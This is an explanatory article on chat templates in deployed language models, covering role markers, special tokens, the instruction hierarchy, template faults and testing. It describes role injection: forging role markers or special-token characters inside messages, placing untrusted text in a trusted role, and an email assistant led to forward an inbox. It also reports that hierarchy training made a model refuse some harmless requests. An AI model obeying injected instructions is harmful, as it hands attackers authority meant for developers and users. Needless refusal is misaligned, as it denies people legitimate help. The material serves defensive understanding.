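# Chat templates and role injection in deployed language models

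## What is a chat template, and what are roles for?

A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single piece of text that a language model reads. The conversation consists of messages from the user and the model, sometimes preceded by a developer's standing instructions. The template sets the order of the messages in the text and the markers that separate them. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language for generating text.

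### One sequence of tokens

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its token ID. The model takes the sequence of IDs and predicts the next one. The software adds that ID to the sequence, and the model predicts again.

Chatbots work in the same way. Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text, then train it further on conversations. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, emphasizes that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like every other model of its type. The extra training changes what the model is likely to write next, but does not give it a second input or a separate channel for each speaker. *Templates for Chat Models*, the company's first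 documentation of the feature, made the same point in 2023, saying that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles".

A role is a label for the source of a message. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Models that can search the web or run programs also have a tool role for the results, and some have a developer role for the builder of the application. Because the model receives only a single sequence of tokens, these labels have to be part of that sequence. Role markers are the tokens that open or close a message and name its role.

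Developers usually build role markers from special tokens, which they reserve for structure and give IDs that ordinary text should never produce. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker that opens an assistant message in that model is a single token with the ID 32001. A tokenizer can also treat the same characters as ordinary text, in which case it produces six smaller tokens with six other IDs. The model can therefore receive different input from text that looks identical on screen.

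An inference engine is the software that loads a model, applies its template and generates text. Two common ones are vLLM and llama.cpp. A developer normally gives the engine a list of messages and gets a reply, without seeing the sequence that the template produces.

### ChatML and the stored template

OpenAI published an early format of this kind, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in March 2023, when it first let outside developers build on the model behind ChatGPT. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that developers would now send a sequence of messages instead of unstructured text, though the model still received these as tokens in the raw ChatML format. Rickard (2023) noted in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that developers could not yet write ChatML themselves through OpenAI's service.

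Take a list of two messages. The first has the role "system" and the content "Answer in one word." The second has the role "user" and the content "What is the capital of Peru?" In ChatML the list becomes one continuous text, which consists of these parts:

| Part of the text, in order | What it is |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | Special token |
| "system", then a line break | Ordinary text that names the role |
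| "Answer in one word." | Content of the system message |
| Marker that closes a message, then a line break | Special token, then ordinary text |
| Marker that opens a message | Special token |
| "user", then a line break | Ordinary text that names the role |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | Content of the user message |
| Marker that closes a message, then a line break | Special token, then ordinary text |
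| Marker that opens a message | Special token |
| "assistant", then a line break | Ordinary text that names the role |

The last two rows are the generation prompt, the opening of an assistant message that has no content yet. The model continues from that point, and its output becomes the reply. Hugging Face warns that without a generation prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

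ChatML needs only two special tokens because the role's name is ordinary text between them, so any word can serve as a role. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different formats. Zephyr has a different marker for each role, while Mistral puts markers around the user's messages and has no opening marker for the assistant's replies.

Formats diverged because each developer had to choose one before any standard existed, and a model works best with the format it saw in training. Hugging Face explained in *Chat Templates* (2023) that it was too late for a common standard because several important models had already been trained on incompatible formats. The company therefore began storing a template with each model's tokenizer, so that users would no longer have to find the format in the documentation and program it by hand.

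The company's engineers had first considered a fixed prefix and suffix for each role, but dropped the idea because several models needed awkward workarounds. A full templating language could express every format they knew of. It also allowed checks and logic inside the template, which they welcomed because it gave users more freedom. They recommended ChatML for new models as the nearest thing to a standard, and its style of marker is still in use, for example in the Qwen3 models that Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* examines. Software from outside the company now uses stored templates too. The volunteer project *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers one replacement file that works in LM Studio, llama.cpp, vLLM and several other engines.

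OpenAI's format kept changing. The first version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), the public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of an assistant message addressed to a Python interpreter. Special tokens in the example mark the start of the message, the recipient, the start of the content and the end of the turn. Such markers separate speakers and also determine where the output goes and when the model stops.

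### Why a role carries authority

Roles began as a way to keep a conversation in order, but they now also determine how much weight the model should give each piece of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each role conveys to the model. Text in the assistant role is the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. Text in the tool role is outside material, which it should take into account but never obey. Models that reason at length before answering have another role for that reasoning, which they are meant to act on.

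When OpenAI released ChatML, the format could already show which text came from the developer, but the models had hardly learned to give that text priority. OpenAI's engineers acknowledged that they had trained on only a few system messages, and that examples in the user's messages influenced the models much more (*openai's chat markup language*, a copy of the ChatML documentation by the GitHub user edwardzjl, 2023).

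In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's system message no more priority than text from users or third parties. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which some roles outrank others when instructions conflict. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool results, such as the text of a web page.

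Under the rule, a model should still follow lower-priority instructions that are compatible with higher-priority ones. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user writes "speak in spanish", the model should comply. If the user says the salesman is now a gardening helper, the model should ignore that instruction if it can and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. Wallace and colleagues were stricter about web pages and other tool results, and for training purposes treated every instruction in them as one to ignore.

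They made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they took a compound request, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking text.

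The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so its numbers don't describe current models. The model trained on hierarchy examples was 63% better at defending against attempts to extract the system message than a version that had the same training without those examples. Its resistance to kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data also rose, by up to 34%. Writing the order of priority into the system message worked much less well than training. The trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

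The idea remained in use after that model. In March 2026 the company explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it assigns a level of authority to every policy and every instruction. Neither developers nor users can override its hard rules. Many of its defaults rank below user instructions, so a user who asks for a mocking portrait of themselves can set aside the default against abuse. The October 2026 revision kept an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Researchers have also continued to add levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five.

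Models may learn some of this ranking even without such training. Much of today's training text consists of conversations with roles, in which the assistant nearly always does what the system message says. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn from this pattern alone to give more weight to text in a high-ranking role.

This gives role markers a security function beyond separating messages, because whoever controls a text's role controls how much authority it has. The hierarchy depends on who sent each message, but the model cannot check the sender and has only the markers and the text between them. If an application places a stranger's web page between user markers, the page gets the user's authority, and nothing in the sequence shows the mistake.

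### Prompt injection, role injection and role confusion

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should treat that text as data. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after the researcher Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence and the model instead followed an instruction inside it. Willison later credited the Twitter user himbodhisattva, who had used the term in May 2022. Goodside typed the instruction in himself, but in indirect prompt injection the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the model will read it. Wallace and colleagues imagine an email assistant that opens a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and follows it.

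The name "injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. An application builds a database command by joining its own text to a visitor's input, and a visitor who types the right characters can make that input part of the command. OpenAI's engineers saw the same danger in ChatML. They described one way to write the format that keeps special tokens separate from the text, and another that combines everything into a single string. They labelled the single string "unsafe" because a user could type the characters of a special token. Database programmers solved their problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison at first hoped that language models could similarly have one input for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult,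 if not impossible, with the way models were then designed.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. The comparison still holds for the software around the model. A tokenizer can keep a user's characters from becoming special tokens, much as a database driver keeps them from becoming commands, but it can't stop the model from following instructions written in ordinary words.

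Role injection is a prompt injection in which the attacker makes the content of a message look as if it came from another role. Some papers call it role spoofing. The attacker may forge a role marker by including text in the message that imitates a real one, or may only copy the way a trusted role usually sounds. Role confusion is the corresponding model error, in which the model attributes text to the wrong role. The two can occur separately. A model may recognise a forgery and ignore it, or may misjudge the source of text that nobody meant as an attack. Ye and colleagues use role confusion to explain prompt injection in general, including attacks that contain no forged marker.

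The boundary between roles can fail in three ways. The template may not match the format the model was trained on, so the input contains unfamiliar markers or lacks ones the model relies on. The model may treat text inside a message as a message from another role, whether or not the tokenizer converts the text's forged markers into special tokens. Or someone may alter the template itself, changing the model's input in every conversation without changing the model or the user's messages.

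## How does a list of messages become the tokens a model reads?

The inference engine runs the chat template on the list of messages to produce one long text, a step developers call rendering. It then passes that text to the tokenizer, which converts it into token IDs.

In this example, a developer has given a model one tool, a function called multiply, taken from Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. The system message is "Answer briefly." and the user asks "What is 5 times 6?" The model produces a tool call, which is a request to run multiply with the numbers 5 and 6. The application runs the function and adds a tool message with the result, "30". The model answers "It is 30." and the user then writes "And 5 times 7?" The conversation now has six messages, and the model has to reply to the last one.

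### The request

A model retains nothing between requests, so the application sends all six messages again. Alibaba's Qwen team shows the usual procedure on its page for the Qwen3-8B model. One command starts vLLM and loads the model. The application then sends the model's name and the list of messages to a web address on the same machine. This request has the same format as one to OpenAI's service, so developers can often switch between the two without rewriting much.

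Most messages in the list have a role and content. The message with the tool call has a list of calls instead of content, each with a function name and its arguments. The tool message has the role "tool", the function's name and the result.

The request also contains the tool definitions, which give each function's name, purpose and argument types in a standard notation called JSON Schema. Developers who use Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, can supply a Python function instead, and the library generates the definition from it.

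### A short template, line by line

The engine passes this information to the template as variables. Hugging Face's *Template writing* lists the standard ones: the messages, the tools, any documents the model should consult, the model's special tokens for the start and end of a sequence, and a switch for the generation prompt. Developers can add their own variables.

The following template produces the ChatML format, with the names OPEN and CLOSE in place of the two special tokens that a real template would spell out:

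```
{{- bos_token }}
{%- for message in messages %}
    {{- OPEN + message.role + '\n' + message.content + CLOSE + '\n' }}
{%- endfor %}
{%- if add_generation_prompt %}
    {{- OPEN + 'assistant\n' }}
{%- endif %}
```

The first line writes the beginning-of-sequence token, which some models need at the start of their input. The next three lines loop over the messages and write, for each one, the opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the content, the closing marker and another line break. If the engine has requested a generation prompt, the last three lines open an assistant message and leave it empty.

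The minus signs remove the line breaks and spaces in front of each instruction. Without them, the indentation that makes the template readable could end up in the model's input. Hugging Face warns template writers about this because the spacing has to match the training format exactly.

This template can't handle the calculator conversation. It ignores the tool definitions, and the message with the tool call has no content to copy. Templates for models that use tools therefore need many more conditions, and some run to over 100 lines. They can also stop with an error if a conversation isn't supported. Some can insert the current date, so the same messages produce different input on different days. *Crate hf_chat_template*, the documentation of a Rust program that renders templates, describes a clock fixed at one moment, which lets developers test such templates reliably.

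### The same conversation in two formats

Qwen's *Key Concepts* and Meta's *Llama 3.1* document the formats of two widely used model families. Following their rules, the six messages produce these two texts:

| Part of the text, in order | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Beginning-of-sequence token |
| System message | Opening marker, "system", line break, "Answer briefly.", instructions for using tools, definition of multiply, closing marker, line break | "system" between two header tokens, blank line, "Answer briefly.", end-of-turn token |
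| First question | Opening marker, "user", line break, "What is 5 times 6?", closing marker, line break | "user" between two header tokens, blank line, instructions for using tools, definition of multiply, "What is 5 times 6?", end-of-turn token |
| Tool call | Opening marker, "assistant", line break, the call between two tags, closing marker, line break | "assistant" between two header tokens, blank line, the call, end-of-turn token |
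| Tool result | Opening marker, "user", line break, "30" between two tags, closing marker, line break | "ipython" between two header tokens, blank line, "30", end-of-turn token |
| Answer | Opening marker, "assistant", line break, "It is 30.", closing marker, line break | "assistant" between two header tokens, blank line, "It is 30.", end-of-turn token |
| Second question | Opening marker, "user", line break, "And 5 times 7?", closing marker, line break | "user" between two header tokens, blank line, "And 5 times 7?", end-of-turn token |
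| Generation prompt | Opening marker, "assistant", line break | "assistant" between two header tokens, blank line |

The formats put tool definitions in different places. Qwen3's template adds them to the system message, while Meta's examples for custom tools put them in the user's message, because Meta trained the model that way. Meta says the system message works about as well and advises developers to test both. IBM's Granite 3.1 has a separate role for the list of available tools, according to the FOSDEM talk *llm tool use in vllm* (2025). The notation can also differ. Command-R was trained to read tools as the first lines of Python functions, so its template translates the JSON Schema into that form.

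The tool result matters more for security. Llama 3.1 introduced a separate role for it, "ipython". Qwen3 accepts a "tool" role in the request but renders the result as what Qwen calls a special user message, and it puts consecutive results in a single user message. Only the tags around a result distinguish it from text the user typed. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks tool results below user messages, and a model with Qwen3's format would have to learn that difference from the tags.

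A model writes a tool call as text, and the engine turns it into structured data for the application. On the next request, the template has to turn that data back into the text the model would have written. The format varies by model; for example, Qwen3 calls the field for the function's inputs "arguments", while Meta's format calls it "parameters". Hugging Face compared Qwen3's template with its predecessors and noted that the older ones could damage the call. They encoded the arguments as JSON even if the application had already done so, which could add a second layer of quotation marks and backslashes. Qwen3's template first checks whether the arguments are already encoded.

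### From text to token IDs

The tokenizer also works in stages, described in Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). It standardises the text if the model requires it, splits it into rough pieces, then applies the algorithm that finds tokens and looks up their IDs. Finally, a post-processor can add special tokens at the beginning or end. In SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, "Hello world" becomes the IDs 9906 and 1917. The second token includes the space before "world".

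The tokenizer never splits a special token. It recognises one by its characters, so it can encode the same characters typed inside a message as a real special token.

A contributor to Qwen's page for Qwen3-8B printed the IDs for a short exchange of greetings. Its first message has the role "user" and the content "Hello assistant", which produces seven tokens:

| Token ID | What it stands for |
|---|---|
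| 151644 | Opening marker |
| 872 | "user" |
| 198 | Line break |
| 9707 | "Hello" |
| 17847 | "assistant", with the space before it |
| 151645 | Closing marker |
| 198 | Line break |

The next message comes from the assistant and begins with 151644, 77091 and 198. The word "assistant" is 77091 here rather than 17847 because no space comes before it. This token is ordinary text, and it acts as a role name because it comes right after an opening marker. The complete exchange has four messages and 35 tokens, of which 11 come from the content of the messages and 24 from the template.

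The Transformers library can render messages and tokenize them in one call. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, the result includes an attention mask as well as the token IDs since version 5. The mask marks positions the model should ignore, such as padding added to make a short conversation match the length of a longer one.

### The generation prompt

The last row of the comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 is the generation prompt. Without it, the model would have to produce the next role marker itself. Hugging Face expects much worse output when a template omits a generation prompt that the model needs, but gives no measurements. Developers often train a model only on the text of its replies, so it may have had little training in producing the markers that introduce them.

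Some chat formats don't need a generation prompt. Hugging Face's guides give Llama as an example, but this applies to the older Llama format, in which the reply directly follows the marker that ends the user's message. For Llama 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the assistant header at the end of every prompt. The vLLM server adds the generation prompt unless the request turns it off, according to vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server*. Training data doesn't need one because it already contains the assistant's replies, and an empty reply at the end would teach the model nothing.

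A generation prompt can also control whether the model reasons before it answers. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen model, ends with the tag that opens the reasoning, so the model always reasons. Qwen3's template normally leaves the choice to the model. If the developer sets enable_thinking to false, the template adds an empty pair of reasoning tags, and the model goes straight to its answer because the reasoning already appears to be over.

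Later Qwen templates put the opening tag in the prompt again. This complicates the software that separates reasoning from the answer, because the tag is sometimes in the model's output and sometimes in its input. vLLM's *qwen3 reasoning parser* handles both cases.

Developers can also write the beginning of the reply themselves, which is called prefilling. To get an answer in JSON, for example, they add an assistant message containing the first few characters of the JSON and ask the model to continue it. Hugging Face's Transformers library then removes the closing marker from that message so that the model continues from the last character. The library returns an error if a developer asks for both a prefill and a generation prompt, because the generation prompt would start a new message instead of continuing the last one.

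### How templates remove earlier reasoning

A reasoning model's reasoning is often far longer than its answer. Keeping all of it would fill the prompt, and old reasoning could distract the model from a new task. The Qwen team therefore tells developers to include reasoning only in the final round of a conversation, with an exception for tasks that take several tool calls.

Qwen3's template applies this rule in two passes. The first goes backward through the messages to find the most recent one that a user wrote. It skips tool results, even when an application has sent them in the user role, by checking for the tags around them. The second pass writes out the conversation and keeps the reasoning only in assistant messages after that message.

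Suppose the model reasoned before it called multiply. When the application sends back "30", the latest user message is still "What is 5 times 6?", so the template keeps the reasoning and the model can continue its plan. Once the user writes "And 5 times 7?", that becomes the latest user message, and the template drops the reasoning from both earlier replies. The new prompt therefore removes some of the earlier text as well as adding new text at the end. The model no longer has the reasoning that led to its tool call, even if the application saved it and sent it with the request.

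An application may send the reasoning in a separate field or leave it in the message content. If there is no separate field, the template finds the closing tag in the content and removes everything before it. The code that Qwen's contributor reproduced doesn't check whether the tag ended a piece of reasoning, so if an earlier reply explained what the tag means, the template would delete the part of the explanation before the tag.

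The template can also add reasoning tags that aren't in the messages. In the exchange of greetings, the last reply is "I'm good", but its tokens begin with an opening tag (151667), a blank line (271), a closing tag (151668) and another blank line (271). The earlier reply, "Hello user", has no such block because a user message follows it.

*Qwen3 8B GGUF*, a copy of the model's documentation, leaves developers to remove old reasoning themselves if their engine doesn't run the Jinja template. Qwen later made this removal optional in Qwen3.6 by adding a setting that keeps reasoning from earlier messages. It recommends the setting for long coding sessions because it reduces repeated work, according to the announcement reproduced in *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*.

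### Two beginning-of-sequence tokens

Both the template and the tokenizer can add the beginning-of-sequence token. Llama 3's template adds it at the start of the text. By default, the tokenizer's post-processor also adds one, whether or not the text already has it. If a developer renders the conversation as text and then tokenizes it separately, the model receives two beginning-of-sequence tokens.

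The user kz919 found this in Meta's own example code for a Llama 3.2 model that reads images. The printed IDs began with 128000, 128000, 128006, 882, 128007 and 271. The first two are both beginning-of-sequence tokens, and the others are the header of the user's message. A single setting in the second step prevents the duplicate:

```
text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    messages, tokenize=False, add_generation_prompt=True)
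ids = tokenizer(text, add_special_tokens=False)
```

The setting stops the tokenizer from adding more special tokens but, despite its name, does not remove the ones the template wrote. Hugging Face considers it safer to render and tokenize in a single call, which avoids the problem.

It is unclear how much harm the extra token does. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance, while the reply to kz919 was that the extra token did not seem to matter much. Neither claim came with a measurement. The extra token shifts everything after it by one position, so a developer who compares two engines may get different answers from the same model and messages.

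Inference engines have also duplicated the beginning-of-sequence token. *llm.chat bos token duplicate* (nike00811, 2025) traced the problem to a vLLM function that rendered the conversation and then tokenized it as ordinary text. vLLM's server does not let the tokenizer add extra tokens to chat requests by default. llama.cpp tries to remove duplicates, but its check could fail when a request's settings differed from the template's. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* changed the engine to use the template's settings. Qwen3 avoids the issue because it has no beginning-of-sequence token.

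### Where the template is stored and who runs it

Hugging Face's library originally saved the template as one long line in tokenizer_config.json, next to the tokenizer's other settings. Newer versions use a separate file, chat_template.jinja, which is easier to read and edit. Featherless AI's *Qwen3 0.6B Thinking* describes a copy of a Qwen model whose maker moved the template from the first file to the second. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, stores the template in the same file as the model's weights. A downloaded GGUF file therefore keeps its old template when the original developer publishes a correction.

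Some developers give a model one template for ordinary chat and another for tools. Transformers chooses the tool template if the request includes tool definitions. Hugging Face advises against supplying more than one template because it confuses users.

When developers host a model themselves, their inference engine runs the template. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, vLLM reads the template from the tokenizer's configuration unless the developer names a different file when starting the server, and it can't serve chat requests without a template. For tool use with Llama 3.1, vLLM's *Tool Calling* tells developers to load a template that comes with vLLM instead of the model's own.

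Engines use different versions of Jinja. Transformers uses the Python version, while others use versions written in languages such as Rust, JavaScript or C++. A template that uses a Python command to lowercase text, for example, may fail elsewhere. Qwen's developers had this in mind when they declined the change proposed by the contributor who printed the token IDs. The change would have marked which tokens came from the assistant, for use in training, but it needed an addition to Jinja that only Hugging Face's library supported. They suggested publishing it as a separate, optional template. Some models come with a format that isn't written in Jinja.

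When a company offers a model through an API, it runs the template on its own servers. The developer sends messages and can change only what the service offers as a setting. Alibaba Cloud's preserve_thinking option, for instance, lets developers keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, undoing the template's removal of old reasoning without access to the template itself. If the company doesn't publish its template, developers know which messages they sent but not the exact text or tokens that reached the model.

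## How do developers change a template, and what can they break?

Developers who host a model themselves can change its chat template without retraining the model. Some need a feature the stored template lacks, such as tool support, and others want to turn reasoning off for simple questions. Developers may also want to change a default system prompt. Qwen2's template, which Hugging Face prints in its training documentation, adds "You are a helpful assistant." to any conversation that doesn't start with a system message. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, removed a similar default in January 2026 because it might confuse users, according to the changelog in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*.

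Developers who fine-tune a base model for chat can choose almost any format, but they also have to change the tokenizer. Hugging Face tells them to register new role markers as special tokens, so that the tokenizer never splits them, and to set the end-of-sequence token to the one that closes an assistant message. If the model already has a chat format, the company recommends keeping it even during further training, since a different one can reduce quality and sometimes weaken safety behaviour. The remaining reason to change a template is to fix it, because developers regularly release models with faulty ones.

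### Ways to replace or adjust a template

In the Transformers library, the template is an attribute of the tokenizer, and a developer can assign a new one from a file:

```
tokenizer.chat_template = open("template.jinja").read()
tokenizer.push_to_hub("model_name")
```

The second line uploads the tokenizer with its new template, so everyone who downloads the model afterwards gets it too.

To change the template in an inference engine, the operator names a template file at launch with `--chat-template` in vLLM or `--chat-template-file` in llama.cpp. llama.cpp's docs used this option to replace DeepSeek R1's official template, which they called buggy, with the project's own. Editing the downloaded file may not be enough. In the vLLM forum thread *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?*, a user had edited the copy in the download folder, but the change took effect only after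 they named a file at launch.

A replacement template can have its own faults. vLLM recommends a special template for Google's Gemma 4, but a user reported in *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* that the template left out the model's reasoning during tool calls. Going back to the model's own template solved the problem.

For smaller changes, an application can send extra variables with a request, in a field called `chat_template_kwargs`. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.2* turns on reasoning by setting `thinking` to true in this field. Variable names differ between models and even between versions. Cloudflare (2026) warned customers that Kimi K2.5 called this variable `enable_thinking` and K2.6 calls it `thinking`. A template ignores variables it doesn't use, so a request with the old name can have no effect and cause no error.

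The variable may also never reach the template. In *custom_pub_chat_template_gemma4.jinja*, a modified template for coding agents, jscott3201 (2026) warns that many programs delete request fields they don't recognise. Reasoning in Gemma 4 then stays off, which is the default. An operator can avoid this by setting the variable on the server, which llama.cpp's *server : support jinja extra template kwargs* made possible.

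Even a variable that reaches the template may work in only some conversations. According to a proposed fix for Gemma 4, when an application turns reasoning off and the last message comes from the user, the template ends the prompt with an empty reasoning block, as Qwen3's does. After a tool result, the template adds no such block, so the model can still reason.

vLLM can even accept a complete template as part of a request. It does not use one unless the operator turns on `--trust-request-chat-template`, an option listed in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. The caution makes sense, since anyone who supplies the template controls every role in the prompt.

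Some models have separate templates for chat and for tools. Transformers finds these by the names "default" and "tool_use", and developers can select any other template by name. A GGUF file may contain only the default template, so llama.cpp's docs show how to fetch the tool template for models such as Hermes 2 Pro and load it separately.

### Why training libraries patch templates

During fine-tuning, the training program computes a loss, a number that is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct next token. To train only on the assistant's replies, the program multiplies each token's loss by a mask *m*, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others:

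```
loss = - sum( m[t] * log p(token[t] | earlier tokens) ) / sum( m[t] )
```

Building the mask requires the start and end positions of each reply in the rendered text. TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, gets these positions from a pair of instructions in the template, `generation` and `endgeneration`, which mark the assistant's part of the text without adding anything to it.

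Their exact position matters. In its patch for LFM2, a family of small models, TRL leaves the opening of the assistant message outside the pair because the template supplies it when the model is in use. TRL puts the closing marker inside because the model has to learn to produce it to stop.

Most released templates lack these instructions. TRL therefore keeps patched templates for about twenty model families and substitutes them automatically when training requires it.

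Reinforcement learning with tools also requires a template to be prefix-preserving, which Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* defines as rendering earlier messages identically whatever comes after them. TRL relies on this to find the tokens that a tool result adds, by tokenizing the conversation with and without the result and comparing the two.

Qwen3's original template fails this test. Hugging Face's example is a conversation in which the user asks for 2 times 3 and the model calls a multiplication tool without any recorded reasoning:

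| Messages in the conversation | Assistant message in the original template | Assistant message in TRL's patched template |
|---|---|---|
| Question, tool call | Empty reasoning tags, then the call | Empty reasoning tags, then the call |
| Question, tool call, tool result | The call only | Empty reasoning tags, then the call |

The original template adds empty tags only if the assistant message is the last one, so they disappear when the result arrives. TRL's version always includes the reasoning block. It also checks for both reasoning tags before splitting a message, so a reply that only mentions the closing tag no longer loses the text before it.

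As a side effect, the patch keeps reasoning from earlier rounds of the conversation, which Qwen3's own template removes. A developer who trains with the patched template and deploys the original therefore gives the model a slightly different format from the one it was trained on.

### Three ordinary faults

**Stray whitespace.** Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, reported in *Chat template issue* that Gemma 4's template added a line break after the model's reasoning. The model itself had not produced one. His log shows the end of the reasoning and the start of a tool call as the model generated them, and then as the template wrote them in the next prompt:

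| Source of the text | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| Model's output | 3393, 236761, 101, 48 |
| Template, on the next request | 3393, 236761, **107**, 101, 48 |

Token 107 is the line break. Engines save their calculations for a prompt and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same tokens. Because of the extra token, llama.cpp could reuse only the first 1,141 tokens of a 1,541-token prompt. Another proposed fix for Gemma 4 addresses a larger change of the same kind. The template drops the reasoning from an earlier tool call when a new user message arrives. In the test, this made about 27% of the saved prompt unusable.

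The obvious fix is to delete the line break, but Luciano Martins, who maintains the template for Google, replied that he had already tried this and that scores on benchmarks of tool use with reasoning had fallen by 7% or more. Gerganov then suggested finding out why the model didn't produce the line break, and acknowledged that llama.cpp might be at fault. The line break looked like a mistake, and only a benchmark could show that removing it made the model worse.

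**A dropped role.** OpenAI's service now prefers the name "developer" for the role that many open models call "system". Suppose an application sends a developer message, "Answer briefly.", followed by a user's question. The result depends on the template:

| Template | What becomes of "Answer briefly." |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3's original renderer | Missing from the prompt, without an error |
| jscott3201's template for Gemma 4 | Appears as a system message |
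| The short ChatML template shown earlier | Appears under the role name "developer", whether or not the model knows it |
| A template that checks roles and calls `raise_exception` | The request fails with an error |

The first result is the worst because the application loses its most authoritative instructions while appearing to work, whereas an error at least alerts the developer to the problem. The contributor who proposed *Add chat_template.jinja* for Kimi K3 discovered this silent loss while translating the model's Python renderer into Jinja.

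**A missing end-of-message token.** Suppose a developer edits the short ChatML template and accidentally deletes `CLOSE`. The end of the calculator conversation changes as follows:

| Version | Rendered text |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Opening marker, "assistant", line break, "It is 30.", closing marker, line break, opening marker, "user", line break, "And 5 times 7?", closing marker, line break |
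| After the edit | Opening marker, "assistant", line break, "It is 30.", line break, opening marker, "user", line break, "And 5 times 7?", line break |

A model already trained on the format may still close its replies correctly. But if the developer fine-tunes a model with the edited template, the training text contains no closing marker, so the model may finish its answer and go on to write the user's next question. Gemma 4 had a related problem, in which two assistant messages in a row produced mismatched opening and closing markers. Martins's fix corrected this in Google's own repository.

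### How Kimi K2 lost its tool calls

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as a model for using tools, but its template left the model's earlier tool calls out of later prompts. The user bchenfireworks proposed a corrected template in *Update tokenizer_config.json*. With the correction, the model's score on tau2-airline, a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, rose from 14% to 50%.

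Moonshot replied that it had forgotten to include the calls. It also asked for each tool result to carry the ID of its call. It found the template too long to review by eye and requested a sample conversation with its rendered text. Moonshot's changelog, which FriendliAI reproduces, dates the repair to 15 July 2025 and lists further changes to the template three days later.

More faults appeared when a developer ran the September version of K2 on vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares the results with Moonshot's own service on about 4,000 test requests:

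| Where K2 ran | Valid tool calls | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, before the repairs | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after the repairs | 1,007 | 318 |

The developer rendered the prompts outside vLLM and sent them to the engine as finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem was in how vLLM used the template. For security, vLLM passes on only the settings that a tokenizer's rendering function lists by name. K2's function accepted the setting for the generation prompt but didn't list it, so vLLM discarded it and the prompts ended after the user's message.

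The next fault involved assistant messages that contained a tool call and no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. K2's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt as code, including the brackets and quotation marks. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

A third problem lay outside the template. K2's call IDs should look like "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes copied the format of shorter IDs in earlier messages, and vLLM then discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old IDs before it renders the conversation.

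Nearly a quarter of the calls on vLLM were still invalid after the repairs. In some of them, K2 called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate, so part of the remaining gap came from the software around the model rather than its template.

### Versions and saved-output tests

A model's name isn't enough to identify its template. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, Google updated Gemma 4 to fix tool calling and shortened answers without changing the name, and users complained. Teams can record the commit identifier that a repository gives each saved change. vLLM's post on Kimi K2 lists the commits with the repairs. jscott3201's template lists the Gemma 4 commit it is based on and the date it was copied.

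A team can then keep the template in its own repository, load it explicitly, and test it against saved output. Each test case contains a conversation, its tools and settings, and the exact text the template should produce:

```
for case in cases:
    text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        case["messages"], tools=case["tools"],
        tokenize=False, **case["settings"])
    assert text == case["expected"]
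```

The test has to compare the template's output with the expected text exactly, since a single line break can matter, and it needs a fixed date if the template inserts the current one. Saving the token IDs as well catches changes in the tokenizer. When a test fails, someone reads the difference and either rejects the change or saves the new text as the expected output.

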